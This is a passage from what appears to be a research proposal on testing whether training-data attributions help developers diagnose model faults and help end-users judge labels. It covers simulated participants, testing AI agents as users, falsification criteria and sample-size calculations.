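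Simulations are more useful before the experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 simulated participants and uses their reasoning to find questions that different groups might interpret differently, before real people answer them. The developers' experiment could also include AI agents that work without a person. These agents would be tested as users rather than as stand-ins for people, since agents already debug models and it is worth knowing whether attributions help them. But an agent's success would not show that a human reader understood the attributions.

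### Which result would count against attribution?

Matlin and colleagues hold that the distinctive value of attribution is explanation. If they are right, the strongest evidence against that value would be a finding that developers with attributions diagnose faults and predict the effects of changing the data no better than developers with search tools.

A nonsignificant result would not be enough to rule out a sizeable benefit. With 55 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success on a single fault would extend about 19 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to ten points either way would require 193 independent results per group, or about 90 developers per group who each diagnose three faults, if the intraclass correlation is 0.2.

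Attributions could also improve repairs without improving diagnoses. They would then be useful for cleaning data, as they already are for some kinds of filtering, but this result would weaken the case for calling them explanations.

The study would count against showing influential examples to end-users if those examples raised acceptance of right and wrong labels by similar amounts, and helped people tell the two apart no better than random photographs did. Averaged over the three accuracy levels, the planned sample could estimate the difference in help between influential examples and random photographs to within about three points either way. If nearest neighbours helped people with the same photographs, the task could not explain the failure. Approximation error could not explain it either, because the influence scores would be exact.
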